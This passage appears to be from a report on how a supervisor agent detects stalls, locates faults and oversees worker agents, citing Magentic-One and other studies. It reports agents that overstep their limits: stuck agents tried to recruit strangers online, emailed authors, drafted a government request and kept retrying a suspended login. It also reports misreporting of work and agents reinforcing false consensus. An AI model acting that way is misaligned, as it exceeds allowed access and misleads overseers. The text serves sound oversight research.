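After each worker's turn, the orchestrator fills in a progress ledger by answering five questions: whether the request is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, whether it is making progress, which worker should act next, and what instruction that worker should get. If the team is repeating itself or has stopped making progress, the orchestrator adds one to a counter. Once the counter passes a small limit, the orchestrator stops the current plan, writes down what may have gone wrong, revises the task ledger and makes a new plan. It also clears the workers' contexts so they don't continue from their earlier mistakes.

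In Microsoft's tests on GAIA questions, replacing this orchestrator with a simpler one without ledgers reduced performance by about 31%. This result supports the procedure as a whole, but it doesn't separate the value of detecting stalls from that of planning or writing down facts.

#### Detecting a stall or an error

A supervisor can learn a surprising amount just by counting attempts. Suppose a worker can do 80% of the subtasks it receives, with a 70% chance of success on each attempt, and can never do the other 20%. After one failure, there is a 45% chance that the subtask is beyond it. After three, the chance is

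0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3³) ≈ 90%

A supervisor that knows nothing about the work can therefore tell when another attempt is probably pointless. It would also catch many of the failures in the largest group of the MAST table by noticing identical searches, rising costs and missed deadlines.

Counting doesn't distinguish slow work from stuck work. A legal subagent that has read 12 regulations without finding the right one may be eliminating possibilities or looking in the wrong body of law. To answer Magentic-One's question about progress, the orchestrator needs some idea of how such a search normally goes. It can ask the subagent what it has ruled out, but a subagent that is looking in the wrong place may still answer confidently.

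The counter also misses failures that look like success. A Reddit user in Mittal and colleagues' study had an agent that reported updating 15 files, but in one of them it had written a function that the program never called. A supervisor could have found this with a text search or a test, without being able to write the function.

Where no test exists, a supervisor can compare answers from several workers, as long as the workers reached them separately. Reid and colleagues describe a conformity bias in which agents reinforce each other's errors and reach a false consensus. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* describes another case, in which agents criticised each other's views and a correct minority view disappeared. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, claims that larger models make this worse because they agree almost completely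 and rarely correct one another. The supervisor should therefore collect every answer before any worker sees another's. If the answers disagree, at least one is wrong, but the supervisor may need a specialist to find out which.

#### Locating the fault

Magentic-One prompts its orchestrator to explain why a plan failed. The same model wrote the plan, and the scores on Who&When give little reason to trust such a diagnosis.

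An experiment may be more reliable than an explanation. The supervisor can give the same brief to a different worker and see whether it fails too. Suppose the brief and the first worker are equally likely to be at fault. With a bad brief, a second worker would fail 90% of the time, and with a good one, 20% of the time. If the second worker fails, the chance that the brief was at fault rises from 50% to

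0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2) ≈ 82%

If the second worker succeeds, it falls to about 11%. The supervisor needs no skill at the subtask to run this test, but it must be able to recognise failure, and the second worker should run on a different model so that the two don't share a weakness. The test also requires another attempt, which makes it a poor choice for long or expensive subtasks.

The test can't show what is wrong with the brief. If two legal subagents both write memos on luggage trailers, the supervisor could ask each what it had assumed about the product, and might learn from the answers that its brief was misleading. A supervisor that already knew the law would see at once what the brief had left out.

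#### Rebriefing, reassigning, redoing and escalating

Different faults need different repairs, and each repair calls for a different kind of knowledge.

| Repair | When it fits | What the supervisor needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Rebrief the same worker | It misunderstood the aim or lacked a fact | What was missing, which the worker may be able to say |
| Reassign the subtask | Other workers succeed with the same brief | Which workers have done well on similar work |
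| Redo it from a fresh start | The failure was accidental, such as a website being down | Whether a new attempt could turn out differently |
| Escalate | Several workers have failed, or a mistake would be costly | Who has the skill or authority to decide |

None of these requires the supervisor to be able to do the subtask. A supervisor that has the skill can also do the work itself, which matters most when every available worker has failed and no person is free to help.

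A repair can also preserve the mistake. When Magentic-One makes a new plan, it clears the workers' contexts but keeps the task ledger. If the ledger lists a false statement as a verified fact, every new attempt will start from it. The orchestrator can reduce this risk by treating each fact behind a failed plan as a guess until a worker has confirmed it from the original source. A supervisor that knows the subject can more easily decide which fact to doubt first.

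To escalate a problem, an agent must know whom it may ask for help. During Magentic-One's development, some stuck agents tried to recruit strangers by posting on social media or emailing textbook authors, and one drafted a freedom of information request to a government body. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because a person stopped them. In another test, agents kept trying to log in to a website until it suspended the account, and then tried to reset the password. Retrying after the first failed login was reasonable, but each further attempt made the situation harder to undo.

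### Proposals for monitoring and tasks that can't be undone

In their framework for delegation, Tomašev and colleagues propose that a supervisor match its oversight to the task. Their paper reports no experiments, although other researchers have tested some of the ideas.

Monitoring could be continuous, periodic or triggered by an event. Tomašev and colleagues think fixed checks may be enough for stable work, but that uncertain work needs people who can step in when something unexpected happens. Magentic-One's progress ledger is a form of periodic monitoring. The test without ledgers gives it some indirect support, but did not compare different schedules. Tomašev and colleagues also ask how many agents one supervisor can reliably oversee, and expect the answer to depend on the task.

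A supervisor may be able to delegate without trusting the worker when the result is easy to verify, such as a mathematical proof. Open-ended research needs either a trusted worker or intensive oversight. Kim and colleagues reported a lower error figure for centralised teams, which is consistent with the idea that checking limits errors, but they did not test whether good checks let a supervisor use untrusted workers safely.

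Tomašev and colleagues also propose that agents show "dynamic cognitive friction", which means stopping to query a request that is permitted but ambiguous in context. Agents normally carry out any request that doesn't break a clear rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass unquestioned through every agent in a long chain of delegation. HiL-Bench tested whether agents ask for missing facts, and leading agents did badly. It did not test whether one questioning agent can stop a misunderstanding in a chain.

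The most useful proposal for a supervisor that lacks expertise is to decide which actions to check by how hard they are to undo. Drafting an email is easy to undo, but sending it, deleting a database or making a trade may not be. Suppose a worker gets 5% of its actions wrong, and a check costs $5 and catches 80% of the errors. If a mistake in a draft costs $1 to fix, the check saves an average of four cents, which is less than it costs. If the action is a non-refundable order for $2,000 of stock, the same check saves an average of $80. The supervisor can make this calculation without knowing why the worker makes mistakes, as long as it has a fair idea of how often.

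For tasks that can't be undone, Tomašev and colleagues call for stricter limits on liability and a steeper "authority gradient", meaning a larger difference in authority between supervisor and worker. But they also warn that steep gradients cause accidents in aviation and medicine, because junior staff don't voice their concerns. A subagent inclined to please may be even less likely to object. The supervisor might reduce this risk by keeping the final decision but requiring the worker to state its strongest reason for not going ahead. None of the studies described here has tested this arrangement, or tested whether oversight based on reversibility prevents more harm than the same amount of checking spread evenly.

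In a related proposal, Mittal and colleagues suggest a "dry run" that shows the user the whole course of a job before the agent does anything consequential. They also recommend showing evidence such as screenshots afterwards, so that the user doesn't have to rely on the agent's own report. Their study supports the need for these tools but doesn't test them.

Someone outside a field can't always tell whether an action can be undone. If the trailer company's agent emails a quotation to a Portuguese shop, the shop may be able to accept it and create a binding contract, even though the email looks no more final than any other. A supervisor that doesn't know contract law could treat every message to someone outside the company as irreversible until a person or a legal agent says otherwise. This would delay some harmless messages, but the supervisor wouldn't need to know which ones were harmless.
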